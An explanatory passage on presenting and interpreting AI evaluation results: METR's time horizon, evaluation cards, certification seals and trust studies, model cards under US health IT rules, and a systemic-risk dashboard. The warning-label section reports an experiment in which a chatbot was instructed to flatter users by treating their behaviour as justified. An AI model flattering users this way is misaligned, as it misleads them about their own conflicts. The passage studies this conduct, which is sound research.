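Readers also need something to compare a score with. The easiest comparison is with a tool that never flags anything. In the X-ray test, 900 of the 1,000 images were healthy, so such a tool would also have been 90% accurate. At the clinic it would be 98% accurate, a higher score than the real tool's, while finding no disease. When one outcome is much more common than the other, accuracy is close to useless as a headline figure.

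Almost any product looks good compared with chance. Comparing the tool with its previous version shows progress, which matters to the developer but doesn't help a hospital that never had the old version. The manager needs a comparison with current practice, which here means radiologists reading the same images. The result of that comparison depends on which radiologists took part, and whether they had the patient's history and their normal amount of time. The manager should probably also ask for the radiologists' results when they use the tool, because that is how the hospital would use it.

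### Where the axis starts

Anyone drawing a chart must also choose where the axis starts. Suppose last year's version of the tool found 87 of the 100 diseased images and this year's found 90. If the axis starts at zero, the new bar is about 3% taller than the old one. If it starts at 86, the new bar is four times as tall, so the new version looks four times as good. Both charts are correct, and anyone who reads the labels can recover the numbers, but readers in a hurry compare the heights of the bars.

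Drawing the intervals for both versions helps readers check an apparent improvement. The old version's interval runs from about 79% to 92% and the new one's from 83% to 94%. These overlap enough that the test may not have detected any real improvement.

Starting an axis at zero can hide important differences. Bars for 99% and 99.9% accuracy look almost the same on a full axis, although the first system makes ten times as many errors. A better chart would show the error rates, 10 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, also on an axis that starts at zero.

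The best-known chart of AI progress usually has a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. This kind of axis can show seconds and hours together. It also makes steady doubling look like a straight line and shrinks the upper part of a wide interval.

### METR's time horizon

That chart comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and shows a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

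1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the result is one half.

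The hours are therefore hours of human work, and they measure how hard a task is. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task typically finishes it several times faster than a person would. Many people mistake the hours for the time an AI can run by itself. *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, introduced the chart with the question "How long can it keep working before it starts making mistakes?" and went on to describe software that would stay on task for a day, then a week.

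The curve cannot answer the newsletter's question. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that time-horizon curves do not show how the risk of failure changes as an agent works through a task. Estimating that change requires repeated runs of the same task, and even then correlations between runs can distort the estimate.

Both the name and an axis marked in hours make this mistake more likely, and its consequences go beyond newsletters. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace.

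The second problem is precision. In December 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the range is 11 times the bottom. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time (METR, 2026). The intervals are wide for the strongest models because the set has few tasks long enough for those models to fail.

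METR has corrected both misreadings in public. About nine months after the chart first appeared, Thomas Kwa, one of the original work's main authors, wrote a list of its limits for METR. His first point was that the time horizon is not how long AIs can work independently. He also wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last. METR now addresses the misreading about independent work in the first frequently asked question on its page. In May 2026 it added a notice there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

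Kwa corrected a third misreading, that people can hand an AI any task shorter than its time horizon. Half of attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail, and the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. An agent using GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Knowing which of these groups a task belongs to would be far more useful than knowing the 50% success rate.

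Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are too contrived and the human sample too small and biased for the chart to tell us much, and that the time horizons are far shorter at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on the chart overestimate the real tasks AI can complete. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) is more favorable to the measure, finding that human time predicted difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole. But it predicted difficulty only weakly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a jump in that range does not mean the same as a jump elsewhere.

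Witkin's conclusion seems too strong to me. When METR (2026) re-estimated its figures with more tasks, most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, as they should if the intervals are accurate. Kwa defends the chart by saying it was always meant to show the rate of improvement over years, which changes little even if any single model's figure has a large error. But people quote the single figures. For Opus 4.5, a safer wording than "4 hours 49 minutes" would have been "It succeeds about half the time on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled newcomer somewhere between 2 and 20 hours."

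### What should accompany a score

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard record to go with every published AI test result. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, then grouped what a report should cover under five headings:

1. Design: what the test is meant to measure, in what context, and why its tasks are a valid way to measure it.
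2. Before the run: the protocol, the scoring rules, the baselines for comparison, and checks on whether the system had already seen the test material.
3. The run: logs and settings detailed enough for someone else to repeat it, and any changes made along the way.
4. Lifecycle: who can get the data, and who maintains the test.
5. Publication: how openly the evaluators report the process and whether others can replicate the result.

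The record also replaces the usual model, test and score with a path of up to five levels: the family of tests, any composite index, the particular test, the part of it, and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5 is claimed to have scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The path shows that this figure is the accuracy on the advanced-maths part of a 500-problem version, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis.

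The X-ray tool's "90%" could be accuracy, sensitivity or specificity, so it also needs a path that includes the measure, the 1,000-image test and the group of patients.

Four signals then warn the reader about a score:

- whether the settings needed to repeat the test are missing
- how much of the documentation exists
- whether the developer or an outsider reported the result
- whether different reporters got different results, or used different set-ups.

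Reuel and colleagues built a working version with one view for researchers and another for policy readers. They ran it over about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had filled in none of these settings and the outsiders had filled in 16.6%. Some of the missing settings may exist in papers that never reached the shared database, so the audit probably overstates how much evaluators failed to record. Whether the settings were recorded elsewhere makes little difference to a reader who has only the published score.

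For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported results, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups. A manager who sees one score from one vendor therefore cannot tell whether a second tester would have agreed.

Reuel and colleagues do not require every field, because they think long compulsory forms are why few people adopted earlier documentation schemes. That is sensible, but a vendor could fill in only the flattering fields, and the completeness signal will help only if buyers look at it. Even with a full card for the X-ray tool, the clinic would have to supply its own base rate to work out that only one flag in six is right.

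## Certificates, grades and warning labels

A buyer who has no time to read the full record of an AI test may look for a certificate or grade instead. Either one signals that someone checked the system, and it saves the buyer from going through the evidence. The clinic's manager could look at a seal for ten seconds instead of spending an afternoon on the X-ray tool's test counts, but the seal is enough only if it covers what the manager needs to know.

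### How a seal might work

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) and *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) both draw on two theories of how a seal affects people. One is signalling theory, which applies when the vendor knows how good its tool is and the buyer does not. The vendor's own praise is weak evidence, because the vendor of a bad tool would praise it too. A signal is an action that reveals whether the vendor's tool is good, and it works only if the vendor of a bad tool would find it hard or expensive to copy.

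The value of a certificate depends on what share of bad tools fail the check, which the seal doesn't show. Suppose half of all X-ray tools are good enough for a hospital, every vendor applies for the certificate, and 90% of the good tools pass. If 20% of the bad ones also pass, a certified tool has an 82% chance of being good. If 80% of the bad ones pass, the chance is 53%, barely better than picking at random.

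According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, people weigh a message carefully when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on quick cues such as a familiar logo. A seal is mainly a quick cue, but a label can also prompt careful thought, for example by showing that one AI model is more accurate and another uses less power.

### Which words the public understands

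DSIT's focus groups with 35 members of the public, who liked certificates as shortcuts, also tested assurance terms. According to Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), the participants had never heard of "AI assurance" but quickly grasped the idea by comparing it with car safety tests and school inspections. Their reactions varied widely by term. The ratings below measure how reassuring each term was, except those for "certified" and "accreditation", which measure how well people understood the term.

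| Term | Rating | What participants made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | High | Practical checks, like those on seat belts and airbags |
| Risk assessment | High | Familiar from work |
| Validation | High | An official, independent check |
| Certified | High | An official body checked and approved it |
| Performance testing | Medium | Something companies do to improve their own product |
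| Impact assessment | Medium | A check on how well the AI works |
| Accreditation | Medium | Much the same as "certified", or vague |
| Formal verification | Low | Jargon, with no clear idea of how anyone would verify safety |
| Conformity assessment | Low | Conforming to what? |

The ratings have little to do with the strength of the evidence. Formal verification was among the least reassuring terms, although it is a mathematical proof that a system behaves in a stated way for every possible input, which is stronger than any test on a sample of cases. Participants also missed the difference between certifying a product and accrediting the organisations that certify products, as UKAS does. The EU AI Act calls its check on high-risk systems a "conformity assessment", so companies will probably use that term with people who find it meaningless.

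These ratings depended on more than the wording. Participants liked "validation" partly because its explanation mentioned independence. They judged "formal verification" as applied to driverless cars, which some would not have used regardless of how the cars were checked.

Participants cared more about whether the issuer was independent and expert than about how certification works. This partly fits signalling theory, since they cared who sent the signal, but they took it on trust that the check was hard to pass.

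### Seals and trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 who matched the Swiss population by age and gender. The researchers used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal whose auditors check 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same uses again, supposing that the AI had earned it.

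Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively. Even with the label, people trusted the high-stakes AI less than they had trusted the low-stakes AI without it.

The study's design may exaggerate the effect. The same people rated the AI before and after seeing the label, which was the main new information they received, so many could have guessed how their answers were expected to change. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a label. The foundation behind the label also paid CHF 2,500 towards recruiting the sample, although it had no part in the research.

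In a preregistered online study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, though trust did increase among people who trusted the issuing institution. Participants had the most trouble understanding seals for verification, even though they wanted verification most.

In a direct test of verification, Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it, if any, to let an online bank's adviser invest. One group got a robot adviser with no information about checks. A second read that TÜV, a German body known for inspecting cars, had certified the robot. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the robot worked correctly, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

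| | No information | Certified | Proved | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |
| Feeling of knowing how the adviser works (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof changed trust. The data also do not support the idea that verification is "decisive for investment behavior", a possibility the paper's title raises and its discussion leans towards. The money was imaginary, and the differences in investment between the three robots were well within chance (p = 0.54). The medians differed by €15,000, but people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can move the median a long way. If the true effect were as big as the gap between the averages, about €4,300, an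 experiment would need around 800 people per group to detect it reliably, and this one had about 130.

The proof made people feel they better understood how the robot worked, which Tausch and colleagues see as a benefit. But people can learn little about how a robot picks investments from a proof that it respects a client's wishes about risk, so some of their new confidence was probably unjustified.

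Half the participants then read that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Both groups were told that the market was part of the reason. Trust was far higher after a gain (Cohen's d = 1.25). One result that depended partly on luck therefore affected trust much more than a mathematical proof did, just as a score on 20 speed dates mattered more than a stated accuracy.

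At least two differences could explain why trust rose in the Swiss survey but not in the German experiment. The Swiss participants compared the same AI with and without a label, while each German participant saw only one adviser. A manager choosing between a certified and an uncertified product makes a comparison like the Swiss one, but a radiologist who works with a single tool does not. The German description of the certificate also included an unusually frank warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which vendors have little reason to put beside a seal.

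A certificate's effect may also fade with use. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people identified bacterial infestations with an AI's help. Before they used the system, certification raised their trust and made them less vigilant, but both effects shrank after they had used it. If the same happens in a hospital, the certificate would matter most in a radiologist's first days with the tool. A manager who never reads images with it might keep relying on the certificate for years.

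Some labels are a single positive word. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024) reports an experiment with 478 people, who read a short text about either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three stories about cars that help with planning, parking or steering. The two groups did not differ in how much they blamed the AI, how confident they would feel driving with it or whether they intended to use it.

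The "trustworthy" group gave higher ratings on two of eight further questions: how easy the technology would be to learn and how much it cared about people's well-being. The difference in ease of learning was barely significant (p = 0.048), and with eight questions one such result could easily be chance. The difference in caring is stronger evidence (p = 0.003), but this group had read a definition of trustworthy AI as AI that should care about ethical norms, so they may have been repeating it. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than no label.

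### Several grades instead of a pass

Scharowski and colleagues point out that a certificate is either present or absent. A buyer who sees no seal on an X-ray tool cannot tell whether the tool failed an audit or its maker never asked for one. A label with several grades can show that a product did badly.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels that rated data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. With each higher grade, people trusted the products more and felt less anxious. Text labels produced more trust than graphical ones, while graphical labels made people willing to pay more for a better grade.

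People rated a product with no label about the same as one with the intermediate grade. If buyers do this in shops, a company with a low grade would do better to show no label, and buyers would mostly see good grades under a voluntary scheme. But participants rated the unlabelled products before they learned that the labels existed. Someone who sees grades on every other product might become suspicious of the one without a label.

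Fischer and colleagues studied labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. They interviewed 16 people who work with AI or study it, and showed them two labels for image-recognition models. The labels gave colour-coded scores for accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness, and an overall grade. The interviewees liked how quickly they could compare models. The researchers did not measure whether the labels changed anyone's trust or choices.

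Several interviewees misread the labels. "Robustness" meant that small changes to an image would not fool the model, but one interviewee took it to mean that the model rarely made things up. Another asked what green meant for him. Others could not tell how the separate scores added up to the overall grade.

The weights behind an overall grade can decide which product ranks higher. Suppose one X-ray tool scores 90 out of 100 for finding disease, 60 for speed and 60 for energy use, and another scores 70, 90 and 80. With equal weights, the second tool wins by 80 to 70. If finding disease counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the first wins by 78 to 76. Fischer and colleagues' software lets users set the weights, which several interviewees liked. One imagined finding out what his boss wanted, setting the weights to match and then presenting the label. Adjustable weights are useful if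 the boss has stated real priorities, but they also let someone pick a product first and then set the weights so that it wins.

What goes on the label also affects what people think about. When the interviewees first described what they needed from AI, they talked mostly about how good its results were. Once they saw the labels, they brought up energy use as often as accuracy. A hospital that wants staff to think about missed disease should therefore include it on the label.

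### Warnings

A warning is meant to lower trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people, with a plan they had registered in advance. Each participant discussed a real conflict in their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no warning. The others saw a banner above the whole conversation, in one of three versions:

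- The chatbot is AI, not human.
- The chatbot is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong.
- The same warning about agreement, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner, which resembles the notices that recent legislative proposals focus on, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the other two, in Cohen's d, compared with no banner. The last two rows include 95% intervals.

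| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Belief that it was objective | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

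The warnings lowered people's belief that they had been in the right by almost as much as they lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, though only the second effect reached significance. The contrast is therefore less sharp than Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that the warnings changed opinions of the chatbot but not its influence. Any true effects are small, but the intervals for belief in being right extend beyond 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, so a modest benefit remains possible. The evidence against a meaningful benefit is firmer for the intention to repair the conflict, at least with the longer warning, whose interval stops short of 0.15.

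The researchers suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it flatters them. These explanations are untested, but they would apply equally to a radiologist who agrees that the X-ray tool misses disease and doesn't believe it has missed any today.

Chatbot companies have shrunk their disclaimers over the years, as Kereopa-Yorke documented. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a permanent banner saying only that a chatbot is AI had no measurable effect, so shrinking such a notice probably does users little harm. Removing a warning about a specific fault might do more. The experiment did not test the common notice that an AI can make mistakes. If that notice works no better than the banner, a company or hospital that displays it could believe it has protected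 people when their behaviour hasn't changed.

### What people say and what they do

People's stated preferences are a poor guide to the effects of labels. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI with a label to one without. Participants in the UK focus groups asked for more detail about assurance, but only after long discussion, and they already used products such as Alexa without that detail. Dorsch and Deroy's "trustworthy" group rated the technology more highly in two respects but were no more willing to use it.

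The robo-advisor experiment found no reliable difference in investment, so it does not show that a label can change behaviour without changing stated trust. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might work on people unconsciously, but there is not yet an effect for this to explain. People who reported more trust did invest more (trust accounted for 24% of the variation).

Even the measures of behaviour in these studies mostly rely on what people say they would do, such as use an AI, apologise or invest imaginary money. A hospital could test a seal properly by having radiologists answer twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice, showing the seal to half of them and comparing RAIR and RSR between the two groups.

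The possible gain is limited because a seal looks the same on every image, so it doesn't help the radiologist tell a correct flag from a false one. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a seal or a general warning can reduce the reliance loss but cannot directly reduce the discrimination loss.

### Who checked, and until when

People want an outsider to do the checking. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. Signalling theory supports this preference, since a vendor with a bad tool can print its own seal as easily as anyone else.

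Some of the practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed wanted a central authority so that companies could not make up their own labels. Others worried that someone could bribe an authority, and preferred an open method they could run themselves to check the result. An outside issuer can combine the two by publishing its method. A company that wants a certificate usually pays the certifier, which may make the certifier less independent. The people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed thought auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they check.

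Too many seals make each one harder to judge. WIK's *Trust in data processing* reports 49 seals and certificates that may be relevant to small and medium-sized German companies, some of which a company could not assess without doing its own research. Scharowski and colleagues note that some products carry the CE mark, which indicates compliance with EU rules, without meeting the standards it requires, and that the extra labels introduced in response confused consumers further.

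According to WIK, seals verify that a product or company met the criteria "at a specific date". The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. That may suit a company's data protection, which changes slowly, but the X-ray tool's maker could replace the model a month after the audit. A certificate for an AI system should therefore name the version tested and lapse when that version changes or after a fixed period, whichever comes first.

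### A narrow certificate read as a general verdict

The most serious failure is that readers conclude much more than the auditor checked, which can happen even when the seal is genuine, the auditor careful and the certificate up to date. Tausch and colleagues describe an early case from online shopping. Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the WebTrust seal, which covered a shop's business practices and security, raised customers' expectations of the quality of the shop's products. They called this the expectation gap.

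People who read a certificate quickly are likely to make this mistake, because they notice the approval and skip the small print about what the auditors approved. The radiologist wants to know whether to believe a flag, sees a seal and takes it as a yes. Nobody has lied, and the vendor has no commercial reason to correct the misunderstanding.

Naming the criteria on the seal does not solve the problem, because people interpret familiar words in their own ways. In the Swiss interviews, 11 of 12 people correctly understood what "security" covered, but only 2 understood what "fair user interaction" covered. The heading "reliability" includes keeping the service running without interruption. A radiologist could easily take it to mean that the tool's answers are usually right, which none of the four headings guarantees. Some interviewees noticed that accuracy figures were missing and warned that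 a label without them could lead to "blind trust".

A narrow proof can be valuable because it is specific. For example, a bank might prove that its robot adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. The result becomes misleading when the bank shortens it to "mathematically verified" and a customer concludes that the robot will not lose money.

The remedy is to put the claim and its limits on the label. For the X-ray tool, it might read: "Version 3.1 found 90 of 100 diseased chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 90 of 900 healthy ones. Not tested on images from portable machines. Checked by an independent laboratory in March 2026. Expires in March 2027 or at the next software update." This takes longer to read than a green badge, but a reader in a hurry sees what the laboratory tested before seeing its approval.

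No experiment described here shows that such wording works. The frank sentences in the robo-advisor study come closest, but every participant who saw the certificate also saw those sentences, so their effect is unknown. A hospital can check its own wording by asking a few radiologists and managers what the label guarantees. If they answer that the tool's flags are probably right, the wording has failed, because half the flags in the test were false.

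## Model cards, dashboards and assurance cases

A label that includes its limits has room for about four sentences. A manager who reads "not tested on images from portable machines" and wants to know which hospitals supplied the test images has to look at the evidence behind the label. That evidence can come as a model card (a short document), a dashboard (which lets readers rearrange the results), or an assurance case (which sets out the argument from the results to a conclusion).

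### What a model card contains

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card for the X-ray tool might look like this, with a few details invented to fill it out:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Moving urgent chest X-rays to the front of the reading queue |
| Uses to avoid | Clearing an image that no radiologist has read |
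| Training data | 60,000 images from two city hospitals |
| Test data | 1,000 images from the same two hospitals, 100 with disease |
| Results | Flagged 90 of 100 diseased images and 90 of 900 healthy ones |
| Results by age | Found disease in 76 of 80 patients under 75, and in 14 of 20 older ones |
| Known limits | No images from portable machines |
| Monitoring | The vendor reviews performance once a year |

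A radiologist needs two or three of these rows, and only when the tool arrives or changes. The purchasing committee needs all of them. It might notice, for example, that the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so the results may overstate the tool's performance. But the vendor supplies every entry, and the card doesn't show whether these results are good enough for this hospital.

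### The US rule that required cards

For nearly two years, US rules have required something like this card for many predictive tools in hospitals. The requirement comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that runs a certification programme for electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors who treat Medicare patients need certified software to take part in a programme that affects their payments (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026).

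ONC published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. These covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data behind it, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

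The rule was much looser about presentation. Developers had to describe the attributes in plain language, but users could reach them by "direct display, drill down, or link out", according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A developer could comply with a card that was several clicks away from the alert it described.

ONC's leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (December 2024) advised clinicians to ask their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" But on December 29, 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the requirement.

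### Why ONC wanted to drop them, and who objected

The proposal cited executive orders and gave four further reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) sets out in a letter opposing it:

1. Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute.
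2. The savings and benefits that ONC had predicted for HTI-1 had not appeared.
3. Other technology companies in healthcare did not have to provide cards, which made oversight inconsistent.
4. Developers would innovate more if they had less to comply with.

It is plausible that few clinicians open a model card while treating a patient. The lack of public evidence that they do adds little support for this, because hospitals have no reason to publish how often staff open the cards. ONC could have asked developers for their usage logs.

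California's attorney general replied with findings from a hospital algorithm inquiry that began in 2022. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how vendors had built their models. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. The attorney general argued that ONC should revise model cards if providers find them hard to use.

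This is good evidence that hospitals want the information and weaker evidence that model cards help them. It is easy to rate transparency as important, and members of a coalition that promotes model cards are likely to do so.

The letter's most useful example is a 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues. Hospitals and insurers across the US used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care, with healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so less was spent on them and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. HIMSS lists a tool's output among the HTI-1 attributes, so a card for this algorithm should have included an entry like "predicted healthcare cost". A doctor with a patient waiting would probably have passed over that entry, but a purchasing committee might have asked why a tool for finding sick people predicted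 costs.

According to Nonalgorithmic, some public comments on the proposal argued that the real readers of the cards are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. If so, how often clinicians open a card at the bedside is a poor measure of its value.

### What the final rule did

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC had proposed, but ONC adopted the part of the proposal on model cards in full. The rule removes the requirements to support source attributes and to let users see and change them, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on December 28, 2026.

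The removal also covers "evidence-based" tools, which apply published medical guidance and make no statistical predictions (Legal 500, *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course*, 2026). Some of the attributes for those tools, such as the developer and the source of funding, are older than HTI-1, so the certification programme will require less disclosure than it did before 2024.

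ONC's final reasons were similar to its first ones. The National Law Review writes that developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the attributes. Developers had to pay for the cards, however, so they had an interest in the answer. ONC added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination. But Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside the FDA's device review. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed removing them, and the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion as it was, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports.

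The government estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the changes together and so does not show what the cards cost. ONC's analysis assumes that developers will invest the savings rather than lower their prices. Hospitals will have to do more of the checking, and hospital and clinician groups objected to this, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule.

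Developers can keep supplying model cards, and hospitals can require them by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

Hospitals should also keep their own records, because a card contains only what the vendor chose to measure before the sale. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. The AI's job may have been to pass doubtful requests to a person, so the difference does not prove that it was wrong that often. But without records, nobody could have known how much the review changed.

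Neither ONC nor its critics seem to have tested whether people who read a model card choose better tools. ONC could have run a fairly simple test by giving purchasing committees the documents for a tool with one serious limit, putting that limit in a model card for half of the committees, and counting how many in each half noticed it.

### A dashboard for systemic risk

A dashboard lets readers choose what to look at, whereas a card shows everyone the same page. Many dashboards follow computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's advice in *The Eyes Have It* (1996) to give an overview first, then filtering, then details on demand. For the X-ray tool, the overview might be the share of flags that proved right this month. A supervisor could filter it by scanner or age group and then open the individual images.

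Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a dashboard for readers outside the AI field. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, meaning those that could affect society at large. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The dashboard, published in September 2026, grades 18 models on all four.

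It opens with a grid of companies and risks. Each cell shows a score out of 100 and a grade from F− to A+. Readers can switch from companies to single models, or from average to worst-case results, and a slider changes how much a model's general ability counts. Opening a row shows the tests behind the grade, each with a one-sentence description and a link to its source. A high grade means low risk, but a hurried reader could think the opposite in a row headed "Systemic risk".

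The scores come from 1,188 questions taken from 19 public tests. The published wording may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers score them only on altered versions: four rewrites and one simulated work situation that puts pressure on the model. The average view uses all the versions, and the worst-case view uses only the lowest score on each question. Switching to the worst case lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points.

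Part of that drop would occur even if the model had no particular weak spot. Suppose a model responds safely to any version of any question 90% of the time, and each response is independent of the others. Its average score is 90, but it responds safely to all five versions of a question only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score is 59. The worst-case score is still the right one for someone worried about an attacker, who can try five wordings, but it understates how safely the model responds to an ordinary user who asks once.

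### What the slider does to the ranking

The slider combines two numbers. If *s* is the safety score, *c* is the model's general ability out of 100 and *w* is the weight that the reader sets between 0 and 1, the displayed score is

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

At *w* = 0, only the safety score counts. At *w* = 1, only ability counts, and a more able model scores lower because it could do more harm.

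In an invented example, model A has a safety score of 80 and an ability of 70, and model B has 60 and 40. With the slider at zero, A leads by 80 to 60. Moving only the slider brings the two level at a weight of about 0.29 and puts B ahead by 60 to 49 at 0.5.

Emmerson and colleagues included the slider partly to make this dependence visible, which is an advantage over a fixed ranking. But as with Fischer and colleagues' adjustable labels, someone can choose the winner first and then set the weight to produce that result. Anyone who quotes a ranking from such a dashboard should also quote the slider setting.

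The formula can also produce rankings that few people would accept. At a weight of 0.5, a highly capable model with a perfect safety score (*s* = 100, *c* = 90) gets 32, while a weak model that complies with most harmful requests (*s* = 20, *c* = 20) gets 40. Readers who want to know which model behaves better would learn more from seeing *s* and *c* side by side.

### What 21 readers understood

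Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore the dashboard without guidance and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. The table shows how many people chose 4 or 5 for some of the statements.

| Topic of the statement | Agreed, of 21 |
|---|---|
| What the score means | 20 |
| Which direction is better | 20 |
| Whether the view is average or worst-case | 17 |
| Where the evidence comes from | 15 |
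| How the weights work | 14 |
| What evidence is missing | 12 |
| What the score does not represent | 10 |

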